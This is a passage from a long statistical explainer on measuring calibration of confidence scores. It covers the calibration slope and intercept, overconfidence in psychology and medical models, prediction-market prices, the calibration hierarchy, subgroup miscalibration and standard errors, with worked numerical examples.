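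The overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, so an error in measuring accuracy affects both the score and the accuracy. Juslin and colleagues give an example with four groups whose true confidence and true accuracy are all 75%. By chance, measured accuracy is 80% in two groups and 70% in the other two. The first two then look underconfident by 5 points and the others overconfident by 5 points, which produces a perfect hard-easy effect even though the true values have none. The same can happen when an analyst sorts parts of a benchmark by measured accuracy. With 100 questions in each part and a true accuracy of 75%, chance alone typically moves measured accuracy by about 4 points. The analyst can avoid the problem by using half of the questions to rank the parts by difficulty and the other half to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy.

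Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies that used two-answer general knowledge questions and found that controlling for the ends of the scale and for this shared error nearly eliminated the effect. In almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory, a model of response errors reproduced the calibration curve with a typical error of three percentage points.

They also separate these artefacts from a more genuine form of regression, in which a person's confidence on hard topics is too high every time. They argue that even this need not be a bias in reasoning. One proposed bias, searching memory mainly for evidence that supports the chosen answer, could explain overconfidence on hard questions. But to explain underconfidence on easy ones, people would have to search mainly for evidence against their chosen answer.

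People will also do worse than their general knowledge would lead them to expect if experimenters prefer questions with surprising answers. Several studies found less overconfidence, or none, with questions sampled at random from a topic. Critics replied that the random samples were easier, so the hard-easy effect explained the improvement. But Juslin and colleagues found a difference between random and selected questions that difficulty did not explain.

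Harvey (1997) objects that the regression account, which attributes overconfidence to noise, seems to use "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one cognitive psychologists set out to explain, and concludes that no single theory covers all the influences on confidence. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) is a critique of Erev and colleagues.

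The objection has some force. People whose answers marked 90% are right 75% of the time will lose money on average if they bet at 90% odds, whether noise or exaggeration is responsible. But because noise can lower the slope, a low slope is weaker evidence about how someone reasons. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) asks when poor calibration justifies calling people irrationally overconfident.

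Imperfect information can also pull the estimates of people who reason well toward their prior expectations. Moore and Healy (2008) report that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others, and that on easy tasks both errors reverse. They argue that this happens because people know little about their own results and even less about other people's, so their estimates of others stay closer to what they expected beforehand.

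### Overfitting

The classic cause of a low slope in statistical models is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its development data along with real ones. The chance patterns do not recur in new cases, so they add noise to the predictions. *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models* treats a slope far below 1 as a sign of overfitting.

The signal-and-noise model gives an idea of the size. With $P$ independent predictors and $n$ patients, the errors in the estimated coefficients add noise of variance

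$$S \approx \frac{P}{n\,w},$$

where $w$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the patients. Take 20 predictors, $T = 1$ and an event that happens to about half the patients, so that $w$ is about 0.2. With 200 patients $S$ is 0.5 and the slope on new patients is about 0.67. With 2,000 patients it is 0.95. The true slope for the smaller sample is probably lower still, because logistic regression also inflates coefficients when it has few patients per predictor.

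Developers can correct for this before they publish. They estimate the slope the model would have on new patients, often by refitting it to random resamples of the data, and multiply the coefficients by that estimate. *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018* (2018), a collection of conference abstracts, includes a model of premature birth whose developers multiplied the coefficients by 0.92. They had data on 1,783 women, of whom 139 gave birth within seven days. They then re-estimated the intercepts so that the predictions would stay right on average.

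Many published models appear to have lacked such a correction. In the abstracts of the following symposium, *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), Allotey, Snell and colleagues report testing existing models for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. They found 131 published models and could test 24 of them on data from 217,415 women in Britain. Calibration was generally poor, with slopes below 1, which they took as a sign of overfitting.

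The slope can also change with the patients, so it doesn't establish on its own that a model is overfitted or underfitted. Some papers nevertheless define the terms by the slope. *Comparing predictions among competing risks models with rare events*, for example, calls a model overfitted if its slope is below 1 and underfitted if it is above 1. In an example from *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023), the slope was 1.01 in the development data, after a correction for overfitting, and 0.78 in new patients. The researchers point to differences between the two groups of patients. Overfitting is a poor explanation for the drop because the corrected slope was already close to 1.

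Diagnosing the cause from the slope is even less reliable when a language model states its confidence in words, because nobody fitted coefficients to predict whether its answers are correct. A slope of 0.5 in that case could come from any of the faults in the tables above.

### What the slope measures

Medical statisticians disagree about the name "calibration slope." Stevens and Poppe argue that the slope alone does not measure calibration, and that the name leads researchers to report it as if it did. Of the 33 validation papers they reviewed, 25 treated the slope as a measure of calibration, one treated it as a measure of discrimination, and seven gave no explicit interpretation. One paper cited a slope of 0.80 as evidence of "reasonable calibration," while another described a slope of 0.64 as a sign of poorer discrimination.

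Stevens and Poppe's main evidence comes from the 12 tests of the thrombosis model. In those tests, the slope had a correlation of 0.95 with the c-statistic, another name for AUROC, but was almost unrelated to overall calibration. They conclude that the slope tracked discrimination in these data.

The signal-and-noise model can explain Stevens and Poppe's findings without treating the slope as a measure of discrimination. The 12 versions of the prediction model shared most of their development data, so they probably had similar values of $k$ and $S$. The patients differed more. In the table that varies only $T$, the slope and AUROC rise together while the average gap stays at zero, which matches their findings. If the developers had doubled every predicted log-odds, all the slopes would have halved and no AUROC would have changed.

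Stevens and Poppe proposed calling the statistic "the Cox slope" or "Cox's measure of spread", because in chemistry and engineering a calibration slope is a different quantity, with physical units, such as the extra current a blood-glucose sensor produces for each unit of glucose. They acknowledged that the name was deeply embedded in medical research. Their most important recommendation was that nobody should report the slope or the intercept alone.

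Some papers class spread as part of calibration and others as part of discrimination, sometimes with the same authors. In an abstract for the 2020 symposium, Stevens and Poppe resolve this by replacing the two categories with bias, measured by calibration-in-the-large, spread, measured by the calibration slope, and ordering, measured by discrimination. Calibration as researchers often define it then requires low bias and adequate spread, and good discrimination requires correct spread and correct ordering. A 2020 reply subtitled "validation stands on three feet, not two" answers "Calibration slope versus discrimination slope: shoes on the wrong feet", which was itself a published reply.

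The separation is useful, but the last part doesn't hold for AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. It fits the discrimination slope better, since exaggerated scores inflate that measure. The word "spread" can also mislead. In the case where compression and noise cancel, the slope is 1 even though the stated log-odds have half the variance of the true ones. The slope compares the spread of the scores with what they can predict, so it can't replace a direct comparison with the truth.

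*X-CAL* (2021), a machine-learning paper on predicting the time until an event, agrees that the slope should not be reported alone, and adds that even a slope of 1 with an intercept of 0 does not guarantee good calibration. It constructs miscalibrated curves whose best-fitting line has those values.

The name is still used, and reporting a second measure alongside the slope is now standard advice. Van Calster and colleagues describe the intercept and the slope as the "height" and "width" of the predictions, and recommend reporting both. For example, ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which suggested about the right width, but its predictions were too low on average. Riley and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the slope with calibration-in-the-large and the O/E ratio, each with a confidence interval, for the whole dataset and ideally for important subgroups.

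## Two meanings of overconfidence: scores for answers and scores for events

People who call a language model overconfident usually mean that it is right less often than its scores imply, so its average gap is positive. When they call a rain forecaster overconfident, they often mean that the forecasts are too close to 0% and 100%. The average gap can be zero even when forecasts have this second fault.

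Overconfidence has two meanings because a confidence score is about the answer the model chose, while an event probability is about one fixed outcome. A higher confidence score always means more certainty, but for an event probability, certainty increases as the probability moves away from 50% in either direction. A 10% forecast of rain is therefore a confident forecast of dry weather. If it rains on 30% of such days, the forecaster was too sure, but the average gap (forecast minus observed frequency) is −20 points, which looks like underconfidence.

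Ariely and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task that psychologists have used. In the first, people choose one of two answers and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%, and overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds the share of correct answers. In the second, people give a probability from 0% to 100% that a statement is true, and overconfidence means that statements rated likely are true less often than the ratings imply, while statements rated unlikely are true more often.

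On the full scale, a calibration curve can also lie below the diagonal everywhere, meaning people overestimate the chance that items are true at every level. Ariely and colleagues note that Harvey counts this as a second type of overconfidence. They disagree and call it "a bias to call items true", partly because the two patterns may have different causes.

| Measure | Scores for one's own answers | Scores for events |
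|---|---|---|
| Average gap above 0 | Overconfident | Too high on average, a lean towards "yes" |
| Average gap below 0 | Underconfident | Too low on average, a lean towards "no" |
| Slope below 1 | Too spread out | Overconfident, meaning too extreme |
| Slope above 1 | Too bunched | Underconfident, meaning too close to the middle |

Weather forecasters read the slope from a reliability diagram. *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide from the Met Office, the British weather service, describes forecasts whose curve rises with the stated probability but less steeply than the diagonal.

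### Turning event probabilities into confidence

Any yes/no forecast can become a confidence score. The favoured side is "yes" if the forecast is above 50% and "no" if it is below, and the confidence is the probability of that side. Suppose that a forecaster answers 400 questions, using 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% equally often, with a slope of 0.5 and a joint intercept of 0:

| Forecast of the event | Questions | Events | Favoured side | Confidence | Right |
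|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | yes | 90% | 75 |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | yes | 70% | 60 |
| 30% | 100 | 40 | no | 70% | 60 |
| 10% | 100 | 25 | no | 90% | 75 |

When the forecasts are scored as probabilities of events, their mean is 50% and half of the events happen, so the average gap is 0. When the same forecasts are scored as confidence in the favoured side, the mean is 80% and the accuracy is about 68%, so the average gap is +12 percentage points. The calibration intercept is 0 for events and about −0.70 for the favoured side, while the slope is 0.5 for both.

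The slope stays the same because log-odds are symmetric around 50%. Let $p$ be the forecast, and suppose that

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{event}) = b\,\operatorname{logit}(p).$$

Let $c$ be the confidence in the favoured side. If $p$ is above 50%, then $c = p$ and the forecaster is right when the event happens, so the log-odds of being right are $b\,\operatorname{logit}(c)$. If $p$ is below 50%, then $c = 1 - p$ and the forecaster is right when the event does not happen. Swapping an outcome for its opposite reverses the sign of its log-odds, so

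$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{right}) = -b\,\operatorname{logit}(p) = b\,\operatorname{logit}(1-p) = b\,\operatorname{logit}(c).$$

Both cases give the same line, so the split between "yes" and "no" answers at a given confidence does not matter.

For yes/no questions with a joint intercept of 0, forecasts are too extreme exactly when the forecaster is overconfident about the favoured answers, so the two meanings of overconfidence agree. Confidence in the favoured side is never below 50%, and the crossing point here is exactly 50%. A slope below 1 makes every score above 50% too high, so the average gap is positive. With a slope above 1, those scores are too low and the gap is negative.

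The average gap on events has no such link to the slope. If the same forecaster had answered only the 200 questions marked 30% and 10%, the mean forecast would be 20% and the event rate 32%, a gap of −12 points. If each of those questions instead asked whether the event will fail to happen, the gap would be +12 points, even with the same beliefs and outcomes. The slope would also stay the same, but the joint intercept would change sign.

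### Where the rescoring fails

The proof works only if the joint intercept is 0. With a nonzero intercept $a$, the log-odds of being right are $a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(c)$ for "yes" answers and $-a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(c)$ for "no" answers. These are two parallel lines, and a single regression on all the answers fits one line to both groups.

Suppose a forecaster has a slope of exactly 1 and a joint intercept of −1, and uses four forecasts equally often. The forecasts average 50% but only 35% of the events happen, a lean towards "yes" of 15 points. After the forecasts are rescored as confidence in the chosen answer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is less than 4 points and the slope falls to 0.87. Rescoring hides most of the lean and makes part of it look like forecasts that are too extreme. The lean reappears if the analyst separates the "yes" answers from the "no"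 answers. Mean confidence is 80% for both, but the "yes" answers are right 61% of the time and the "no" answers 91%. An analyst who has only confidence scores for yes/no questions should calculate the average gap for each side separately.

Questions with more than two options break the rule in another way. Suppose a model gives probabilities to four options and doubles the true log-odds between every pair, so the true odds are the square root of the stated odds. If it gives 70% to its favourite and 10% to each of the others, the favourite is right 47% of the time. If it gives 70% to the favourite and 30% to one other option, the favourite is right 60% of the time. So accuracy at a score of 70% depends on how the model divides the remaining 30%, which the confidence score does not record.

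In the special case where the rivals always share the remainder equally, the slope survives but the intercept does not. With $k$ options, the line for the favourite is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{right}) = b\,\operatorname{logit}(c) - (1-b)\ln(k-1).$$

With two options, the last term is zero. With four options and a slope of 0.5, it is −0.55, so a score of 90% corresponds to a 63% chance of being correct, compared with 75% without the term. The line meets the diagonal at $1/k$, the score for a pure guess.

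When every option is scored as a separate event, the average gap is 0 for any model, so it cannot reveal overconfidence. The probabilities for one question add up to 1 and exactly one option is right, so with four options the mean probability and the event rate are both 25%.

Statisticians and psychologists often call the two-parameter regression the linear log-odds model, or LLO. Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, extend it to any number of categories. They choose one category as a baseline and give each of the others its own shift and slope:

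$$\ln\frac{g_j}{g_0} = \ln\delta_j + \gamma_j \ln\frac{x_j}{x_0}.$$

$x_j$ is the stated probability of category $j$, $g_j$ is the recalibrated one, and the subscript 0 marks the baseline. The shifts $\delta_j$ capture a lean towards particular categories, and the slopes $\gamma_j$ capture probabilities that are too extreme or too close together. If every $\delta_j$ and $\gamma_j$ is 1, the probabilities are already calibrated. A likelihood-ratio test of this has two degrees of freedom for each category except the baseline. The choice of baseline affects the results, although Vennos and colleagues found the effect to be small.

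When applied to a neural network that sorts pictures into ten categories, the recalibration model has 18 parameters. For one blurry picture of a plane, the network gave "plane" a score of 94%, which recalibration lowered to 80%. For a clear picture with a score of 100%, the recalibrated score still rounds to 100%.

### Prices in prediction markets

Prediction markets provide many event probabilities. A contract on an exchange such as Kalshi or Polymarket pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so traders often read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Le's 2026 study *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* tested this reading on 353 million trades in 429,000 yes/no contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket.

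Le sorted the Kalshi trades into 216 cells, by six subjects, nine periods before the outcome and four trade sizes, and fitted a separate slope and intercept in each. The main analysis used only prices from 5 to 95 cents, to avoid the extreme log-odds at the ends of the scale, and required at least 200 trades in each cell. Widening the range to 1 to 99 cents changed the overall pattern little.

The table gives some of the slopes. Polymarket timestamps are uncertain by about three hours, so Le left the last three hours out of the comparison. The averages cover the seven earlier periods.

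| Time before the outcome | Politics, Kalshi | Politics, Polymarket | Sports, Kalshi | Cryptocurrency, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 hours | 1.32 | 1.51 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 12 to 24 hours | 1.48 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 1.83 | 2.08 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 1 week to 1 month | 1.83 | 1.67 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| Over 1 month | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.74 | 1.36 |
| Average of seven periods | 1.61 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 1.12 |

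Political prices were too close to 50% in almost every period. With a slope of 1.83 and no intercept, a political contract at 70 cents a week before the outcome has about an 83% chance of paying out. The average intercept for politics was −0.006, although individual cells varied by about 0.2 in either direction. Le calls this underconfidence, which fits both meanings here because the prices were not extreme enough and the side that traders favoured won more often than its price implied.

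Sports prices were close to calibrated during the last week before the event. More than a month ahead, they were about as compressed towards 50% as political prices. Weather was the only subject whose prices were too extreme shortly before the outcome. The same patterns appeared when Le fitted a flexible rising curve instead of a straight line in log-odds. With that curve, events priced at 75 cents happened 89% of the time in politics, 78% in sports and 69% in weather.

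Pooling contracts can hide differences within a subject. Between one and three hours before the outcome, politics contracts on Kalshi had a slope of 0.93, apparently close to ideal, but the slope was 1.81 for contracts on the Electoral College and −0.14 for contracts on the Biden administration.

The slopes are also less certain than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades on one election share a single outcome and are not independent evidence. Accounting for this made the standard errors about 50 times larger than they were when each trade was treated separately. When Le treated the 216 slopes as exact, a model with terms for subject, period and trade size explained 87% of the variation between them. When Le included their uncertainty, the same kind of terms explained about 46%, and estimation noise accounted for roughly half of the variation. Political prices still stood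 out as too close to 50%.

Le suggests that strong disagreement between political traders keeps prices near the middle, but the data cannot establish the cause. Combining opinions can have this effect even without that kind of disagreement. Ariely and colleagues tested a theorem about averaging the estimates of people who rely on different information. As more people are included, the average gets better at separating true statements from false ones but also more underconfident. A market price is not a simple average of beliefs, so this effect is only a possible part of the explanation.

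In trading returns, the counterpart of a slope above 1 is what economists call the favourite-longshot bias, in which buyers of unlikely outcomes lose more than buyers of likely ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, measured it on about 588 million Polymarket trades. In politics, purchases below 10 cents lost 16% with contracts weighted equally and 46% with dollars weighted equally. Purchases at 90 cents or more gained 1.0% and 1.4%, respectively. This agrees with Le's political slopes.

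Across all subjects, cheap purchases lost 6.3% on average when each contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when the researchers first grouped related contracts into events. Even when each contract counted equally, the cheap contracts paid out more often than their prices implied, by 0.24 percentage points on average. A return divides the error by the price, so errors on the cheapest contracts dominate the average return. Trading losses on cheap contracts are therefore weaker evidence about the slope than they seem.

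In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) studied contracts on the daily high temperature in ten cities. Each day's market has several temperature ranges, usually 7 to 11, and exactly one wins. Six hours before the daily peak, ranges priced from 75 to 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied, which fits Le's finding that late weather prices are too extreme. For ranges priced at 10 cents or less, the largest error was about 1 point, two days before the peak.

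Qiu and Qiu argue that one intercept and one slope cannot correct low, middle and high prices separately. They fitted a more flexible curve on data up to May 2026, but its improvement in accuracy scores on the July data was too small to distinguish from zero. Few ranges have high prices, so correcting those prices barely changes a score averaged over all ranges.

### Judgments of blood cells

Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, fitted the same two parameters to human judgments. They avoided the ambiguous word "overconfidence" by calling a slope below 1 "over-extremity" and a negative intercept "over-prediction".

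Their 300 participants, all novices, viewed images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. They knew that half of the cells were blasts. In the first phase, they judged 100 cells and learned the true type after each one. In the second, they judged another 100 and saw an image classifier's prediction after each judgment. In the last phase, they worked alone, without feedback.

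The classifier was right about 94% of the time. Three groups of 100 people saw its output in different forms. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate system because the classifier had learned from human probability judgments. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

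In the first phase, the average slope was between 0.28 and 0.29 in all three groups, and the intercepts were small, between 0.07 and 0.13. Ignoring the intercept, a slope of 0.29 means that a cell rated 90% likely to be a blast was actually a blast about 65% of the time. Almost half of the judgments were either at most 10% or at least 90%, but only about 70% fell on the correct side of 50%. These participants were overconfident in both senses, but the average gap on events would barely have shown it. Someone who answered 0% for half of the cells and 100% for the other half would have a gap of zero even if they were guessing.

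In the last phase, the slope of the group that had seen the original probabilities rose to 0.55, so a judgment of 90% corresponded to a probability of about 77%. The slopes of the other two groups hardly changed. The improvement also appears in measures that use no logarithms, which matters because participants could answer 0% or 100%. ECE fell by about 0.05 in the group that improved and did not fall in the others.

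A slope can rise because judgments become less noisy or less exaggerated. Less noise should also help people distinguish blasts from other cells, but accuracy rose by only 3 to 4 points, and by similar amounts in every group. Hegeman and colleagues then corrected each participant's judgments with the fitted line, which removes any uniform change in certainty, and compared how informative the corrected judgments were before and after exposure to AI. They found little gain and no clear difference between groups. Participants had apparently learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells they should be more certain about. This comparison was exploratory and relied on inspecting graphs. The experiment took about an hour, so it gives no evidence on whether the improvement lasts.

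## What both measures miss and how precisely they can be estimated

Scores can have an average gap of zero and a slope of exactly 1 and still be wrong at every level of confidence. Suppose that a model answers 3,000 questions and gives a third of the answers a confidence of 55%, a third 75% and a third 95%:

| Confidence | Answers | Right if calibrated | Actually right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
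| 55% | 1,000 | 550 | 624 | +74 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 750 | 640 | −110 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 950 | 986 | +36 |
| All | 3,000 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 0 |

The calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, but ECE is 0.073. The third of the answers with the top scores is very reliable, but answers scored 55% and 75% are almost equally accurate. A user who needs 70% accuracy would accept the answers marked 75%, but only 64% of them are right.

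The regression misses this because its two equations use only the sum of the differences and their sum weighted by the log-odds of confidence. Here the plain sum is 74 − 110 + 36 = 0, and the weighted sum, with log-odds of 0.20, 1.10 and 2.94, is 14.8 − 120.8 + 106.0 = 0.

If a model uses only two confidence levels, a calibration-in-the-large of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 guarantee that accuracy matches confidence at both levels. With three levels, one pattern of error can go undetected, and each additional level adds another. For scores of 55%, 75% and 95%, the worst undetected case has accuracies of about 38%, 100% and 87%, with an ECE of 0.167.

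More data would not help, because with these accuracies the likelihood-ratio statistic for the overall test is 0 whether the model answers 3,000 questions or 3 million. Platt scaling would leave the scores unchanged. It can also create this situation, because scores corrected by Platt scaling always have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the data used to fit the correction, whatever errors remain.

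### Four levels of calibration

In the paper that defines the calibration hierarchy, Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which implies the ones before it. In terms of confidence scores, they are:

| Level | What must hold | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average confidence equals overall accuracy | Average gap or calibration intercept |
| Weak | The calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 | The two regressions |
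| Moderate | Among answers with the same score, the share of right answers equals the score | Reliability diagram or smoothed curve |
| Strong | Accuracy equals the score for every kind of case | Separate checks for each kind of case |

The 3,000 answers above are weakly but not moderately calibrated. Moderate calibration is the ordinary definition of calibration and the lowest level that provides the guarantee against harmful decisions described earlier.

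In two simulations, Van Calster and colleagues showed how a prediction model can reach only weak calibration. In one, the risk of the event depended on the logarithm of a continuous measurement, such as a blood marker, but the model used the measurement itself. In the other, the model left out a strong interaction between two predictors, meaning that the effect of one depended on the value of the other. They fitted each model by ordinary logistic regression to 10,000 simulated patients and checked it on the same patients, which guarantees a perfect intercept and slope. Only a flexible calibration curve revealed the errors.

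Strong calibration is unachievable in practice. For a medical model, a "kind of case" is one combination of predictor values, and four predictors with three values each make 81 combinations. In a test on 100 simulated patients, many combinations had a single patient, so their event rates could only be 0% or 100%. The combinations' event rates came close to the predictions only when the researchers used 10 million patients to develop the model and another 10 million to test it. They therefore recommend aiming for moderate calibration.

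A language model's confidence scores are not computed from a list of predictors, so the nearest equivalent of strong calibration is that the scores are calibrated for every type of question. Nobody can check this in full, because there are endless ways to divide questions into types.

### What a smoothed curve adds

A smoothed calibration curve estimates accuracy at each level of confidence without requiring a straight line in log-odds. One common method, loess, fits a small regression at each score to the answers with similar scores, giving the closest ones the most weight. The analyst has to choose how wide a neighbourhood to use, just as binning requires a choice of bins. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between the curve and the diagonal, a smoothed version of ECE.

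Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, tested how well loess curves reveal a faulty model. They simulated datasets of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 patients and fitted models that omitted part of the true relationship. When a model ignored a moderately or strongly curved effect, the average curve bent away from the diagonal at every sample size. Sorting patients into ten groups by predicted risk showed the same pattern with more scatter. When a model ignored an interaction, the curve gave modest evidence of the error if the interaction was strong and none otherwise.

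When a model lacked both a yes/no variable and its interaction, the average calibration curve showed nothing wrong. The loss appeared in the model's discrimination instead, with AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.69 in the most extreme case. A model that lacks information can still be calibrated, so missing the omission isn't a defect of the curve.

The curves were stable where most predictions lay and varied widely at the very highest predictions. Most confidence scores stated by a language model are multiples of 5%, so an analyst can often calculate accuracy at each score directly, without smoothing, if enough answers share that score.

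Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, propose a test that needs neither bins nor smoothing. The analyst sorts the cases from lowest to highest score and keeps a running total of outcome minus score. If the scores are moderately calibrated, the total wanders randomly around zero. The analyst uses the final total to test whether the scores are right on average, and the largest distance between the total's path and a straight line from its start to its end to test for other departures from moderate calibration.

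For the 3,000 answers above, the running total is +74 after the answers marked 55%, −36 after those marked 75%, and 0 at the end. The test divides these totals by the square root of the sum of $p(1-p)$, which is 22. The largest distance is then 3.4, and the 5% threshold is 1.36. (The theory assumes that all scores differ, so only the totals at the end of each level are meaningful here. They can understate the largest distance but not exaggerate it.)

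In Sadatsafavi and Petkau's simulations, the likelihood-ratio test on the intercept and slope was the most powerful when the errors followed a straight line in log-odds, but it could have low power when they did not. They also applied their own test to a model that predicted death after a heart attack and had been developed on only 500 patients. The average prediction was close to the death rate in 23,034 other patients (p = 0.49), but the rest of the test rejected calibration (p < 0.001). The model underestimated risk when it predicted less than 23% and overestimated it when it predicted more.

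### Errors that cancel between groups

Scores whose calibration curve lies exactly on the diagonal can still be miscalibrated for every type of question. Suppose half of the questions are about history and half about chemistry, and a model uses each of two confidences, 60% and 90%, equally often in both subjects. At those confidences, it is right 52% and 82% of the time on history, and 68% and 98% of the time on chemistry. The combined accuracies are exactly 60% and 90%, so the scores are moderately calibrated, but the model is overconfident by 8 points on history and underconfident by 8 points on chemistry.

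Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found a larger case. They studied Laya, a small model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. On 1,065 questions, its mean confidence was only 2.7 points above its accuracy. When they divided the questions by type, the result was very different:

| Question type | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Average gap | ECE | ECE possible by chance |
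|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 63.3% | 68.7% | −5.4 points | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 12 options | 270 | 94.7% | 72.2% | +22.5 points | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Rating scale | 89 | 66.7% | 58.4% | +8.3 points | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 84.3% | 96.0% | −11.7 points | 0.154 | 0.195 |

The last column gives the 95th percentile of ECE in simulations of perfectly calibrated scores, which have a positive ECE by chance alone. The last two groups are therefore too small to show miscalibration. For the 25 yes/no questions, even an ECE of 0.154 could arise by chance.

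The pooled ECE was 0.073, about half the average ECE of the four groups. Correcting all questions with a single temperature raised the pooled ECE to 0.173, because the 12-option questions needed much softer probabilities and the questions with 3 to 5 options needed sharper ones. Using a separate temperature for each question type lowered it to 0.039 on questions not used to fit the temperatures.

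The questions were synthetic and another language model had labelled them, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in real use. The corrections also worked less well on an entire question set that Khan and Misri had left out of the fitting. Even within the group of questions with 3 to 5 options, the average gap ranged from −22 points for Japanese texts to +15 for Arabic ones.

The slope can also hide differences. For the Kalshi politics contracts, the pooled slope was nearly ideal even though the slopes for individual topics differed widely.

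### Standard errors

An estimated intercept or slope depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Pavlou and colleagues give formulas for the variance of both estimates. Write $w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome with probability $p_i$, and $x_i$ for the log-odds of the score. If the scores are well calibrated, then

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\alpha) \approx \frac{1}{\sum w_i}, \qquad \operatorname{var}(\hat b) \approx \frac{\sum w_i}{\sum w_i \sum w_i x_i^2 - \left(\sum w_i x_i\right)^2}.$$

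The formula for the slope is easier to interpret in another form. With $\bar x$ for the average log-odds, weighted by $w_i$, it becomes

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat b) \approx \frac{1}{\sum w_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}.$$

The slope can be estimated more precisely when the scores are far apart on the log-odds scale, just as a road's gradient is easier to measure between two distant points than between two close ones.

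For 300 calibrated answers, with 100 each at 55%, 75% and 95% confidence, the weights are 0.2475, 0.1875 and 0.0475, and they add up to 48.25 over all the answers. The standard error of the intercept is $1/\sqrt{48.25} = 0.14$. The weighted average of the log-odds is 0.82, and the weighted sum of squared distances from it is 32.4, so the standard error of the slope is $1/\sqrt{32.4} = 0.18$.

If the scores are instead 85%, 90% and 95%, the weights add up to only 26.5, the weighted sum of squares falls to 5.17, and the standard error of the slope rises to 0.44. This happens because the total weight falls by a factor of 1.8 and the weighted variance of the log-odds by a factor of 3.4.

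The next table adds a model that gives only scores of 95%, 97% and 99%. Each row has 300 answers, divided equally between the three scores. The last column shows the number of answers needed for a 95% confidence interval around a slope of 1 to be no wider than 0.3.

| Scores | Wrong answers expected | Standard error of average gap | Standard error of intercept | Standard error of slope | Answers needed |
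|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 75%, 95% | 75 | 2.3 points | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1,600 |
| 85%, 90%, 95% | 30 | 1.7 points | 0.19 | 0.44 | 9,900 |
| 95%, 97%, 99% | 9 | 1.0 points | 0.34 | 0.65 | 21,800 |

As the scores rise and bunch together, the average gap becomes easier to measure in percentage points, but the slope becomes much harder to estimate. With scores of 85% to 95%, an estimated slope of 0.4 falls within the range that perfectly calibrated scores would produce 95% of the time. With scores of 55% to 95%, the same estimate would be strong evidence of miscalibration. The values in the last row are rough because the formulas assume large samples and that row has only nine wrong answers.

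The calibration slope is very hard to measure on a benchmark of ordinary size if the model almost always states high confidence. Readers may therefore learn little about such a model's calibration from a published slope, whether it is 0.7 or 1.0.

The same pattern holds for medical models. Pavlou and colleagues calculated how many patients are needed to estimate each measure with a standard error of 0.15 when 10% of patients have the event. For the slope, the required sample falls from 2,020 patients at an AUROC of 0.64 to 510 at 0.80, because better discrimination goes with more widely spread predictions. For the calibration intercept, it rises slightly, from 510 to 580.

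### Repeated answers to one question

The formulas assume that the answers are independent. This is false if a researcher asks the same question several times, because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Statisticians call such groups of related answers clusters.

When answers come in clusters of $m$ per question, the variance of a simple average is about $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the answers were independent, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two answers to the same question. Suppose the 300 answers in the first row of the table come from 30 questions, each asked ten times, with a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 5.5 times as large, as if there were only 55 independent answers, and the standard error of the average gap rises from 2.3 to 5.4 points. If all ten answers to a question have the same confidence,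 the standard error of the slope grows by the same factor, from 0.18 to about 0.41.

There are two standard remedies. Cluster-robust standard errors sum the errors within each question before calculating the variance, so errors in the same direction increase it. The cluster bootstrap draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each one, and recalculates the slope and the gap. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) resamples questions 1,000 times in this way.

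The right unit to resample is sometimes larger than a question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) evaluates models that interpret the internal states of other language models. Its test has 6,000 answers but only 20 secret words, with 300 answers for each. The main confidence intervals treat the answers as separate. The paper then repeats its comparisons by resampling whole words, and again by resampling the words and the two kinds of prompt together. The trades in Le's study of prediction markets needed similar treatment because many of them shared one outcome.

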